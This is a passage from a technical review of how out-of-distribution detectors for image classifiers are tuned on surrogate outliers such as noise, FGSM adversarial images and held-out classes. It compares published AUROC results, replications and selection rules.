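The standard mode is matched tuning, which uses 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers. The other mode replaces the outliers with FGSM versions of ID images. Lee and colleagues expected the regression to give a weight near zero to any layer that doesn't help. When the regression is tuned on FGSM images, however, the layers that get this low weight would be those that don't help to recognise FGSM images.

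The table shows their AUROC results on the CIFAR datasets. The first number in each pair comes from tuning on real outliers and the second from tuning on FGSM images.

| ID data and network | SVHN | TinyImageNet | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 98.1% → 97.6% | 98.8% → 98.8% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 99.1% → 95.5% | 99.5% → 99.0% | 99.7% → 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 97.2% → 91.8% | 97.4% → 97.0% | 98.0% → 97.9% |
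| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 98.4% → 84.4% | 98.2% → 87.9% | 98.2% → 82.3% |

They also tested networks trained on SVHN, where the largest loss was 1.7 points. Of all 18 combinations, 12 lost less than one point. The exception is the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, whose FPR95 looks worse than its AUROC. Its FPR95 on LSUN was 9% after tuning on LSUN and 43% after tuning on FGSM images. On SVHN, it rose from 8% to 58%.

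Lee and colleagues say that their detector, tuned on FGSM images, outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers. But ODIN had the higher AUROC in four of the 18 combinations, three of which used house numbers as the outliers.

ODIN performed badly when tuned on FGSM examples. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, its AUROC on SVHN fell from 93.9% to 72.0%, below the plain softmax score's 79.5%. On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, FGSM-tuned ODIN matched the softmax score's results exactly, which suggests that tuning selected a temperature of 1 and no pixel shift.

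### The reviews, and a stricter protocol

NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published the reviews. One reviewer objected to the standard mode, arguing that a developer who knows what the outliers look like has "just a typical toy problem of two class classification". The reviewer accepted that earlier work did the same but thought it was time to stop, and asked for the whole evaluation to assume unknown outliers. The submission already included the FGSM results, which the reviewer called very good and wanted to be more prominent. After the authors replied, the reviewer still asked for a better experimental setup.

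Another reviewer asked where the adversarial images came from and noticed that the softmax results were the same in both modes. The results had to match because the softmax score has no parameters to tune.

Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adopted the reviewer's position. Their method changes the training loss and needs no tuning on outliers. They compared it only with FGSM-tuned versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, because they considered those results more realistic. Their method had a higher AUROC than the FGSM-tuned Mahalanobis detector in five of 18 combinations, including all three for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, but it would have had a lower AUROC in all 18 against the results that Lee and colleagues got by tuning on real outliers.

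Tuning on adversarial examples is more realistic, but it still involves assumptions. Macêdo and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a suitable attack strength for each combination of dataset and network.

### Two replications

Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the FGSM tuning with more kinds of outlier and reported the results in their *Supplementary Material*. They found no explanation of how to choose the attack's settings, so they used those in the code Lee and colleagues released. The table gives the AUROC for DenseNets, again with matched tuning first and FGSM tuning second.

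| Outliers | CIFAR-10 as ID data | CIFAR-100 as ID data |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| LSUN, shrunken | 99.0% → 98.8% | 97.0% → 96.7% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunken | 98.9% → 98.6% | 96.8% → 96.5% |
| SVHN | 98.9% → 97.2% | 96.5% → 93.2% |
| MNIST | 99.4% → 98.5% | 99.8% → 87.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97.9% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 80.3% |
| LSUN, cropped, frame removed | 93.6% → 91.5% | 85.4% → 84.2% |
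| LSUN, cropped, with black frame | 89.1% → 73.2% | 91.7% → 62.4% |
| Food-101 (photographs of dishes) | 80.4% → 77.2% | 67.1% → 72.5% |

Techapanurak and colleagues concluded that FGSM tuning is about as unstable as tuning on real outliers of the wrong kind. They suspect it works only if the perturbed images resemble the outliers, which nobody can count on in practice.

However, in 45 of the 49 combinations for which they report both, the FGSM-tuned detector had a higher AUROC than the average from tuning on each of the other outlier datasets. The low result on Food-101 is also mostly due to the Mahalanobis score, which is poor at detecting photographs of food, rather than to the surrogate. Even after tuning on Food-101 itself, the CIFAR-10 detector reached only 80.4%, well below the 89.9% of the softmax score.

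Kamoi and Kobayashi's replication is more worrying. They built on the same code and tested the same kinds of network as Lee and colleagues. After tuning on real outliers, the two studies agree to within 0.2 points everywhere. After tuning on FGSM images, they still agree to within 2.3 points for the DenseNets and for the networks trained on SVHN, but not for the ResNets trained on CIFAR:

| ID data | Outliers | Tuned on real outliers, both studies | Tuned on FGSM, Lee and colleagues | Tuned on FGSM, Kamoi and Kobayashi |
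|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 99.5% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.4% | 84.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 98.2% | 87.9% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 98.2% | 82.3% | 65.4% |

Each study scored higher in some cases, so neither had a better procedure overall. Tuning on a real dataset can work even worse than tuning on adversarial examples. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the CIFAR-100 ResNet's detector on images of house numbers, its AUROC on LSUN was 43.4%.

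### Do the outliers have to resemble the perturbed images?

The conjecture of Techapanurak and colleagues is hard to test directly because "resemble" could mean many things. One possible meaning is similar roughness, or variation between neighbouring pixels, which fits a good part of the evidence.

FGSM makes images rougher. If the signs of the perturbation at two neighbouring pixels are roughly independent, the expected squared difference between those pixels grows by $2\eta^2$. At $\eta = 8/255$, this increase equals the squared difference between two pixels about 11 levels apart on the 255-level scale, which is a large gap for a smooth region such as a patch of sky.

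The shrunken outlier sets are rough too, for an unrelated reason. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet images in common use contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. To show how much this gives away, they built a detector that knows nothing about objects. It adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$\mathrm{TV}(x)=\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{neighbours}}\big(x_i-x_j\big)^2$$

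and scores an image by how far this total lies from the average over the training images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the AUROC was 95.7% on shrunken LSUN and 90.5% on shrunken ImageNet. Tack and colleagues then made new versions of both sets with a correct resizing operation, and the AUROC fell to 44.1% and 52.8%. The new sets also contain different photographs, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but a score that measures only roughness had nothing left to go on.

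Proper detectors also did worse on the corrected images. On LSUN, AUROC fell from 97.5% to 90.3% for Tack and colleagues' own method, trained without labels, and from 89.2% to 77.7% for an older method that learns to recognise rotated images. They did not test the Mahalanobis detector, but it is likely to benefit from the artefact because it uses the network's early layers, which respond to fine detail. Lee and colleagues noticed that these layers often separated outliers better than the last layer did on LSUN and TinyImageNet. So the near-perfect results on the shrunken sets, which make up two of the three columns in Lee and colleagues' CIFAR results, may partly reflect tuning on one kind of pixel noise to detect another.

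At the other extreme, FGSM tuning loses the most on images with large plain areas. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have flat backgrounds, and on CIFAR-100 the FGSM-tuned detector loses 12 and 18 points on them compared with matched tuning. The black frame around the cropped LSUN images, which covers 21% of the area, is also perfectly flat.

With matched tuning on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the frame helped the Mahalanobis detector as it had ODIN, raising the AUROC from 85.4% to 91.7%. The features therefore contain a usable sign of the frame. But with FGSM tuning, the frame lowered the AUROC by 18 to 23 points on all four networks that Techapanurak and colleagues tested. The FGSM images used to fit the regression were rougher than normal, so it had no examples linking flatness to outliers. It may even have learned to treat flatness as a sign that an image is in-distribution.

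Roughness can't explain everything. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the CIFAR-100 ResNet lost 10 points on TinyImageNet and 16 on LSUN. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's FGSM tuning, the ID side included copies of images with random noise added, so a regression that reacted to any pixel noise would have made mistakes on its tuning data.

#### What the distance measures

Kamoi and Kobayashi offer a more general reason why FGSM images can stand in for real outliers. They split the squared Mahalanobis distance into contributions from the principal components of the features, the directions in which the training data vary most, second most and so on:

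$$d(x)=\sum_{i}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation along component $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it. The last layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 components, and the first nine explain about 70% of the variance. A classifier that used only those nine was as accurate as one that used all 512 (94.1%), while one that used only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

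Detection, by contrast, depended more on the later components. With SVHN as the outliers, the distance over components 10 to 512 had an AUROC of 94.1%, about the same as the full distance, while the first nine components gave 88.1%. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class means with a single overall mean, which discards all information about classes, and the AUROC stayed at 93.9%. The detector works mainly by measuring activity in directions that the classifier hardly uses.

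House numbers and FGSM images look very different, but both vary more than ID images in those directions, and this score depends on that variation, just as ReAct depends on the large activations that noise and photographs of plants share. This explains why tuning on FGSM images can work, and why it suits the Mahalanobis detector better than ODIN, because ODIN relies on the classifier's confidence, which FGSM attacks.

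Kamoi and Kobayashi added ODIN's score to the logistic regression as one more feature. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with matched tuning, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 99.1% to 99.4%. With FGSM tuning, it lowered the AUROC from 67.5% to 38.2%, well below chance, because the regression had learned the feature's weight from adversarial examples rather than real outliers.

#### A surrogate that is too easy for this detector

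The shared property concerns a single layer, and FGSM images may give too little guidance for tuning the balance between layers. Lee and colleagues' detector, fitted to FGSM images, recognised new FGSM images with an AUROC between 99.6% and 99.9% on all six networks. Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 ResNet reached 100.0% on FGSM images but 67.5% on house numbers.

That looks like saturation, in which case small differences in the sample or the attack strength determine the regression's weights. This would explain why two studies with such similar results after matched tuning can differ by 28 points after FGSM tuning. Matched tuning constrains the weights no more tightly, but this does little harm because the test images come from the same dataset as the tuning images.

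A developer could check for this before deployment by refitting the weights with several attack strengths and different samples of ID images. If the weights change a lot while the AUROC on FGSM images stays near 100%, the surrogate isn't determining them.

### Perturbed images that are too close to the ID data

FGSM images are hard to recognise for detectors that were not fitted to them. Lorenz and colleagues attacked the test images of standard datasets and ran 16 post-hoc detectors on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for FGSM images ranged from 53% to 84%. The softmax score had an AUROC of 81% and an FPR95 of 67%. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 79%, while the version that Lee and colleagues fitted to such images had more than 99%.

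This is partly appropriate, because an FGSM image of a dog still shows a dog and is therefore ID by the OpenOOD definition. Many of the images also fail to mislead the classifier. In Lorenz and colleagues' experiments, FGSM succeeded on only 59% of attempts against the CIFAR-10 network. A developer who sets the threshold on these images, giving equal weight to misses and false alarms, will get a low threshold and many false alarms, as with the close surrogate in the one-dimensional example. Lee and colleagues avoid that problem by using FGSM images only to choose the score parameters and setting the threshold on ID data.

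Tuning on adversarial examples can also produce poor score parameters, especially if the developer picks a stronger attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, keeping the total change within the same limit. It can make the classifier more confident in a wrong class than it is in its predictions on ordinary images. The table shows the AUROC that Lorenz and colleagues report for three detectors.

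| Detector | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet (ResNet-50), FGSM | ImageNet (ResNet-50), PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 81.1% | 43.6% | 70.5% | 4.1% |
| Energy score | 81.0% | 39.6% | 74.4% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 79.2% | 84.5% | 52.9% | 99.95% |

On ImageNet, the energy score ranks nearly every PGD image as more familiar than nearly every ordinary one. A logistic regression trained on these images would give that score a negative weight, and the detector would then accept the unfamiliar objects that the energy score normally flags. The Mahalanobis detector flags almost all of these PGD images, as one would expect if it is sensitive to directions that the classifier does not use.

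Lorenz and colleagues advise against using FGSM to test a detector's robustness because it is a weak attack. That weakness is an advantage for tuning, because a single step usually lowers the classifier's confidence, as an unfamiliar object tends to do, without then raising its confidence in a wrong answer.

### Other attacks

Lee and colleagues also wanted their detector to catch adversarial images themselves, and FGSM is a more natural surrogate for that task. They fitted the layer weights to FGSM images and tested the detector on three other attacks: BIM, which repeats the FGSM step; CW, which searches for a small perturbation by numerical optimisation; and DeepFool, which seeks the smallest change that alters the predicted class. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC was 98.9% on BIM, 93.9% on CW and 78.1% on DeepFool. Fitting the weights to each attack separately gave 99.6%, 95.8% and 91.6%,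 respectively.

The loss from tuning on FGSM is smallest for the attack most like it and largest for the one that changes the image least, although the CIFAR-10 DenseNet showed no loss even on DeepFool. Kamoi and Kobayashi got similar results for these attacks on the same kinds of network. None of the attacks in these tests was designed to evade the detector. Lorenz and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a particular defence have generally found a way around it.

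## Held-out classes as the surrogate, and a direct comparison

FGSM images still show familiar objects, and random pixels show none. A developer who wants photographs of unfamiliar objects but has no outside dataset can remove some known classes from the training data, train a new network on the rest, and use the removed classes as outliers. Removing trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, for instance, provides 10,000 training photographs to tune on. These come from the same collection as the remaining training images and were prepared the same way, so no black frame or resizing artefact sets them apart.

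### Earlier uses of held-out classes

Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM images in 2018, but Mondal and colleagues later presented these images as a new way to tune detectors without a given outlier set, and called Gaussian noise the only earlier attempt. Held-out classes are older still and come from *open-set recognition*, where a classifier has to identify the known classes and reject everything else.

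Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, extended cross-validation by holding out whole classes. They trained classifiers on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested them on all ten. A standard classifier that is about 98% accurate when trained on every digit did far worse. They used this procedure to evaluate classifiers. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, recommended it for choosing a rejection threshold, with a different group of classes left out in each round.

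Later studies held out different shares of the classes. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) treats half the training classes as unknown. *On the Challenges of Open World Recognition under Shifting Visual Domains* (2021) holds out two of the 11 classes available at the start.

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018) used held-out classes to train a detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*. They split the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 into five groups and trained five networks, each with a different group as its outliers. The training loss makes a network spread its probabilities more evenly on its outliers than on its ID images. All five networks should therefore spread their probabilities more evenly on a novel image, whereas an image from a familiar class is an outlier for only one of them. But they still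 used iSUN photographs to choose their hyperparameters and to decide which stage of training to keep. iSUN consists of scenes, as does LSUN, one of their test sets, so their method still depended on a surrogate that resembled some of the test data.

### How the method works

Mondal and colleagues use held-out classes only to tune a post-hoc detector. For a network with $n$ classes, the procedure is:

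1. Remove $M$ classes at random and train a network of the same design on the other $n-M$.
2. Repeat this with new random choices until there are $R$ networks.
3. For each network, draw $S$ tuning sets. Each contains images from the remaining classes as ID data and an equal number from the removed classes as outliers.
4. Find the detector parameters $\phi$ with the best average result over all networks and tuning sets.
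5. Do all this for several values of $M$. For each one, draw fresh tuning sets, measure the tuned detector on them, and keep the $M$ with the best result.
6. Use the parameters found with that $M$ on the original network, which knows all $n$ classes.

Step 4 minimises

$$\ell(\phi\mid M)=\frac1R\sum_{i=1}^{R}\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}L\big(\phi;\,f_i,\,D_{ij}\big)$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network, $D_{ij}$ is its $j$-th tuning set, and $L$ is the negative AUROC. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new candidate on the basis of the results so far. Averaging over networks matters because a single split can be unrepresentative. Trucks are hard to recognise as unfamiliar if cars are still among the known classes, and easier if cars have been removed too.

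The last step assumes that a setting affects the full network much as it affects the reduced ones. This is more plausible for relative settings. VRA and PLF, for example, place their breakpoints at quantiles of the ID activations, so the breakpoints adapt to each network. ReAct's clipping level is instead an activation value, which may suit one network better than another.

### Noise, FGSM and held-out classes compared

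Mondal and colleagues compared the three surrogates on the detectors ReAct, KNN, VRA, PLF and ASH. ASH sets all but the largest activations to zero and gives the remaining ones a common value. Its one parameter is the percentage of activations it sets to zero.

For the noise images, they drew each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 32, 64 or 128, and clipped it to the range from 0 to 255. With a standard deviation of 128, about a third of the values are clipped. For FGSM, they used perturbations of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 1/255, 3/255 and 26/255. Lorenz and colleagues used 8/255, which is between the two larger sizes. They chose among the standard deviations and perturbation sizes in the same way as among values of $M$.

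The test outliers came from OpenOOD v1.5. The table shows the AUROC averaged over all test sets after tuning on noise, FGSM and held-out classes, in that order. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The first three columns are for a ResNet-18.

| Detector | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
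| ReAct | 1 | 89.3 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 76.8 / 79.2 / 80.7 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 87.5 | 87.2 / 85.0 / 86.6 | 79.8 / 81.8 / 81.5 |
| ASH | 1 | 77.9 / 81.0 / 79.8 | 79.1 / 79.2 / 79.0 | 87.2 / 89.4 / 88.4 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.4 | 83.0 / 82.4 / 82.7 |
| KNN | 1 | 92.0 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 / 81.6 | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.5 | 71.4 / 82.6 / 82.6 | 71.0 / 71.0 / 71.3 |
| VRA | 3 | 74.5 / 89.0 / 89.8 | 68.7 / 79.1 / 80.8 | 86.1 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 82.3 / 83.2 / 85.2 | 81.0 / 80.4 / 81.1 |
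| PLF | 7 | 86.0 / 87.6 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 80.1 / 80.9 | 81.5 / 80.3 / 87.1 | 84.5 / 84.2 / 86.4 | 80.0 / 77.8 / 80.8 |

For VRA and PLF, held-out classes gave the best average in all ten cases, but usually beat the next-best surrogate by less than two points. For the one-parameter detectors, they gave the best average in only five of 15 cases.

The averages hide larger differences on individual test sets. The ImageNet results below are for the ResNet-50.

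| ID data | Detector | Outliers | Noise | FGSM | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VRA | CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | PLF | MNIST | 51.8% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet | KNN | iNaturalist | 63.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet | VRA | SSB-hard | 64.4% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| ImageNet | ReAct | iNaturalist | 96.1% | 92.4% | 94.9% |
| ImageNet | ASH | Textures | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
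| ImageNet | PLF | Textures | 95.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% |

On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, noise was the best surrogate for ReAct on four of the five test sets, and FGSM was best for ASH on four of the five. With the MobileNet, noise was best for ASH on all five.

Mondal and colleagues write that held-out classes were best for PLF on all five test sets with the ResNet-50, but their table shows this for only three. Noise was well ahead on Textures and slightly ahead on OpenImage-O. Some of their printed win counts are also wrong, and one of these errors makes their method look worse by crediting it with one win for KNN on the MobileNet when the values show three.

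By a count from the values, held-out classes were best in 39 of 54 tests of VRA and PLF. For ReAct, ASH and KNN, they were best in 32 of 81, little more than the 27 expected if all three surrogates were equally good. Many of the margins were also tiny. For KNN on CIFAR-10, held-out classes were best on all six test sets, but by less than 0.1 points each.

#### Rankings of detectors

After tuning on noise, PLF ranks last of the five detectors on CIFAR-100, and VRA ranks last on CIFAR-10. After tuning on held-out classes, both rank second, behind KNN. A paper can therefore make a new detector look better than an old one by choosing a surrogate that suits the new one.

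Real outliers cause the same problem. Mondal and colleagues tuned several detectors on different outlier sets from the OpenOOD benchmark and plotted the mean and standard deviation of the FPR95 for each test set. On both a DenseNet and a ResNet-18, the FPR95 varied enough with the tuning set to change the detectors' ranking.

### Why the number of parameters matters

For the one-parameter detectors, the median gap between the best and worst surrogates in the table of averages is 0.8 points. For VRA and PLF, the median is 3.2 points, and the gap exceeds 12 points in three of the ten cases. This agrees with Shafaei and colleagues' finding that methods with more to fit were generally the most overrated.

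However, the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much the surrogate matters. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate made a difference of 15 points for VRA, which has three parameters, and only 3 points for PLF, which has seven. How far the parameters can change the ranking of images matters more.

ReAct replaces large activations with the clipping level, so a large activation never counts for less than a small one. VRA does not have this restriction. It applies

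$$h\mapsto\begin{cases}0 & h<a\\ h+g & a\le h\le b\\ b & h>b\end{cases}$$

to each activation $h$. With $a=0.5$, $b=2$ and $g=1$, an activation of 1.5 becomes 2.5, while an activation of 3 becomes 2. The smaller activation now counts for more, which can reverse the order of two images. PLF can go further, since one of its slopes may be anything from −5 to 5, and a negative slope makes rising activations count for less and less.

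This freedom is useful if the surrogate resembles the real outliers, and harmful otherwise. Noise is probably a saturated surrogate here because it is so different from photographs, and the spread of the results fits this explanation. With Places scenes as the outliers for CIFAR-10, VRA tuned on noise had an AUROC of 71.7% with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, presumably over separately trained copies of the network. When tuned on held-out classes, it had an AUROC of 89.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

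A bad surrogate can also make a sophisticated detector worse than a simple one. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, the softmax score, which has nothing to tune, averages 80% on the two near-OOD sets. VRA averages 65% and PLF 69% when tuned on noise. When tuned on held-out classes, they reach 80% and 81%, almost no better than the softmax score.

KNN is the exception among the one-parameter detectors. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, using noise to choose its number of neighbours, from 1 to 500, lowered its score by 11 points on average. Unlike ReAct, it evidently has no broad optimum on this network. On the MobileNet it did badly with every surrogate, scoring 62% to 63% on iNaturalist, so better tuning would not have helped.

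### Nearby and distant outliers

Images from held-out classes differ from ID images in what they show but not in style, so they are near-OOD. Mondal and colleagues also compared them with real outliers, which tests whether a detector tuned on nearby examples catches distant ones too. In each pair below, the first AUROC comes from the OpenOOD surrogate (TinyImageNet for CIFAR-10, OpenImage-O for ImageNet) and the second from held-out classes. The ImageNet results are for the ResNet-50.

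| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.1% → 87.5% | 90.4% → 91.0% | 77.4% → 77.4% | 93.7% → 92.6% |
| ASH | 75.3% → 78.0% | 78.5% → 80.7% | 78.2% → 78.2% | 95.7% → 95.3% |
| KNN | 90.6% → 90.5% | 93.0% → 92.8% | 71.1% → 71.5% | 90.2% → 89.9% |
| VRA | 88.9% → 87.4% | 92.1% → 91.6% | 77.8% → 75.3% | 94.9% → 91.9% |
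| PLF | 89.7% → 86.8% | 92.7% → 90.6% | 76.8% → 78.1% | 95.3% → 91.9% |

Mondal and colleagues describe the two kinds of tuning as generally comparable, which is fair for the one-parameter detectors. On ImageNet, tuning PLF on held-out classes gains 1.3 points on near-OOD and loses 3.4 on far-OOD. Held-out classes gave a lower far-OOD average for all five detectors on both ImageNet and ImageNet-200.

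The OpenOOD surrogate has an unfair advantage because OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets, but that can't explain all of PLF's loss. Even if the version tuned on OpenImage-O had a perfect AUROC on OpenImage-O, it would still average 92.9% on iNaturalist and Textures, compared with 92.4% for the version tuned on held-out classes.

Tuning on noise has the opposite bias. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, noise-tuned PLF averages 71% on near-OOD and 93% on far-OOD, while held-out classes give 78% and 92%. Noise-tuned PLF did best on Textures, which fits the tendency of noise to favour detectors that respond to fine detail. A developer who expects unknown species would prefer held-out classes, while one who mainly expects irrelevant pictures might do better with noise.

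The CIFAR-100 results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a detector tuned to catch nearby outliers will also catch distant ones. After tuning on held-out classes, all five detectors did worse on MNIST digits than on TinyImageNet photographs, although digits look far less like the training data. The gap was largest for ASH, which had an AUROC of 73.8% on MNIST and 80.3% on TinyImageNet. ASH could do better on the same digits, reaching 83.1% when tuned on FGSM images.

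Held-out classes can also be contaminated. ImageNet has one class called "sunglass" and another called "sunglasses". If the random draw removes only one of them, the detector learns to flag objects that the network was trained to recognize. Averaging over several splits reduces the effect of such overlaps, and a developer who knows the classes could remove both members of a pair together.

### Choosing how many classes to remove

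Removing too few classes gives a narrow sample of outliers, while removing too many produces networks unlike the one the developer will deploy. Mondal and colleagues tried removing 1 to 5 classes from CIFAR-10, 5 to 40 from CIFAR-100, 10 to 40 from ImageNet-200 and 50 to 300 from ImageNet.

Their rule for choosing among these values has the same flaw as their rule for noise levels. Each $M$ is tested on different outliers, so picking the highest result favors the $M$ whose outliers are easiest to detect. In the one-dimensional example, such a rule would pick the far surrogate, which gives the worst detector.

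In practice, the rule did limited harm to the choice of $M$. Mondal and colleagues also report test results for each $M$, and matching these with their main results shows which values the rule selected. On ImageNet-200, it chose the smallest value, 10, for ReAct, ASH and PLF. For KNN, it chose either 10 or 20, which gave identical results. For ASH, KNN and PLF, these were the worst choices on the real test outliers, about 0.9 points worse than the best. For VRA, the rule chose the best value, 40.

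On ImageNet, the rule never selected the smallest $M$, so it isn't consistently biased toward removing few classes. With the ResNet-50, every value it selected scored within one percentage point of the best. Changing $M$ affected PLF the most, with its test average ranging from 85.1% to 87.3%, and barely affected KNN and ASH.

The flaw could matter more for noise, since results depend heavily on the noise level. If the rule picks the level that is easiest to detect, the surrogate is likely to be saturated, and noise may do worse in the comparison than it would at a better level. Some of the advantage of held-out classes may therefore come from the rule.

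A fairer rule would test every candidate on the same outliers. The developer could take the parameters found with each $M$, test them on the simulated outliers for every $M$, and keep those with the best average performance. This needs no further training because the networks already exist.

### The cost of retraining

Each random split at each value of $M$ requires training a separate network. Mondal and colleagues used 50 networks for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200, and 30 for each network design on ImageNet. They report that an experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation. This can hardly include training an ImageNet network from scratch, because even one pass over a million images in half an hour means processing more than 500 images a second, and training normally takes dozens of passes.

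They acknowledge that the amount of training required could be a problem for large language models and for tasks such as segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Since $M$ made little difference to most detectors, a developer could fix it in advance and train networks only for that value, which would reduce the number of networks for ImageNet from 30 to five.

It may be possible to avoid retraining altogether. Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues (2019), in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification*, studied how to recognise which model of camera took a photograph and reject cameras that are not on the list. They trained one network on 18 camera models to extract features, then fitted various classifiers to those features. They compared three ways of choosing the classifiers' parameters:

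- *Closed* tuning used no unknown cameras.
- *Open* tuning treated half of the 18 cameras as unknown, although the network had trained on all of them.
- *NetOpen* tuning used additional cameras that the network had never seen as the unknowns.

The main measure averages the share of photographs from known cameras that the classifier attributes correctly and the share from unknown cameras that it rejects. The best result was 82.7% with open tuning, 79.9% with closed tuning and 78.5% with NetOpen tuning. Across 360 comparisons covering all classifiers, features and measures, open tuning beat NetOpen tuning 188 times and lost 172 times, though NetOpen's wins were larger on average. Classes that the network had already seen were therefore about as useful for tuning as new ones.

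It's unclear whether this would hold for post-hoc detectors. Mendes Júnior and colleagues refitted the classifier without the cameras that served as unknowns, whereas a trained network still has a logit for every class. A developer would have to delete the logits of the held-out classes or, for KNN, their training images from the set of possible neighbours. Even then, the network has learned features that separate those classes from the rest, so they would probably be easier to detect than classes it wasn't trained on.

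Classifiers that take their classes as text also need no retraining. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, classifies an image by comparing it with a list of class names, so deleting a name makes that class unknown. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) did the equivalent with a similar model for sound. They split 50 kinds of recording into 25 known and 25 unknown, but used the unknown ones for testing, not tuning.

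### Outliers mixed from ID features

For tuning, Liang, Hou and colleagues made artificial outliers from ID data without removing any classes. Their detector, LogitGap, measures how far the largest logit stands above the next ones. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, \dots$ and the sign arranged so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N}z_{(j)}\;-\;z_{(1)}$$

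The only parameter is $N$, the number of logits to use. For an image with logits 8, 5, 2 and 1, the score is −4.5 with $N=3$ and about −5.3 with $N=4$. Using more logits adds information, but on ImageNet most of the thousand classes are unrelated to a given image, and their logits add mainly noise.

To choose $N$, they take the feature vectors $f_i$ and $f_j$ of two ID images from different classes and compute

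$$f_{\text{outlier}}=\alpha f_i+(1-\alpha)f_j+\beta\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I)$$

They make 100 such outliers from 100 ID images. They then pick the $N$ for which the average of the second to $N$-th logits on the outliers most exceeds that on the ID images. The largest logit doesn't affect this choice because it doesn't depend on $N$.

They checked the result against real outliers, using CLIP with the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-OOD is a hand-checked outlier set with 637 classes.

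| Outliers | $N$ from artificial outliers | FPR95 | $N$ from these real outliers | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 88 | 77.4% | 100 | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 88 | 72.0% | 110 | 71.6% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 88 | 75.4% | 90 | 75.4% |

The artificial outliers led to nearly the same setting as the real ones, and the miss rates differed by at most 0.4 points. This is good evidence that a surrogate made from ID data can replace real outliers for this detector.

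Choosing $N$ was not very difficult, though, because any value from about 100 to 400 gives an FPR95 within about two points of the best on all three sets. Setting $N$ to 20% of the number of classes, which requires no outliers, gives an average of 75.2%, compared with 74.9% after tuning. Tuning helps somewhat more on easier outliers, where it lowers the average from 43.4% to 41.1%. Like ReAct, LogitGap works well with many values of its one parameter, so a crude surrogate is enough.

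The agreement also shows only that real and artificial outliers lead to the same $N$ under this selection rule, which uses average logits and ignores their spread. With real NINCO images, the rule gave $N = 100$, although an $N$ near 400 would have lowered the FPR95 on NINCO to 76.4%.

Making the outliers requires its own settings. Liang, Hou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3 throughout, but set $\beta$ to 0.8 for ImageNet and its 100-class version and to 0 for the versions with 10 or 20 classes. CLIP's features in this experiment have 512 dimensions, so noise with $\beta=0.8$ has a typical length of $0.8\sqrt{512}\approx 18$. If the features have length 1, as they normally do when CLIP compares an image with text, the noise is much larger than the mixture of two known classes, and the outliers point in nearly random directions.

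## Setting the threshold without outliers

After choosing $N$ for LogitGap, a developer still has to set a threshold, as with every other detector. This requires only ID data. The developer usually scores ID images that the network did not train on and places the threshold so that the top 5% of scores lie above it. The detector will then raise false alarms on about 5% of new ID images from the same source.

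### The conformal p-value

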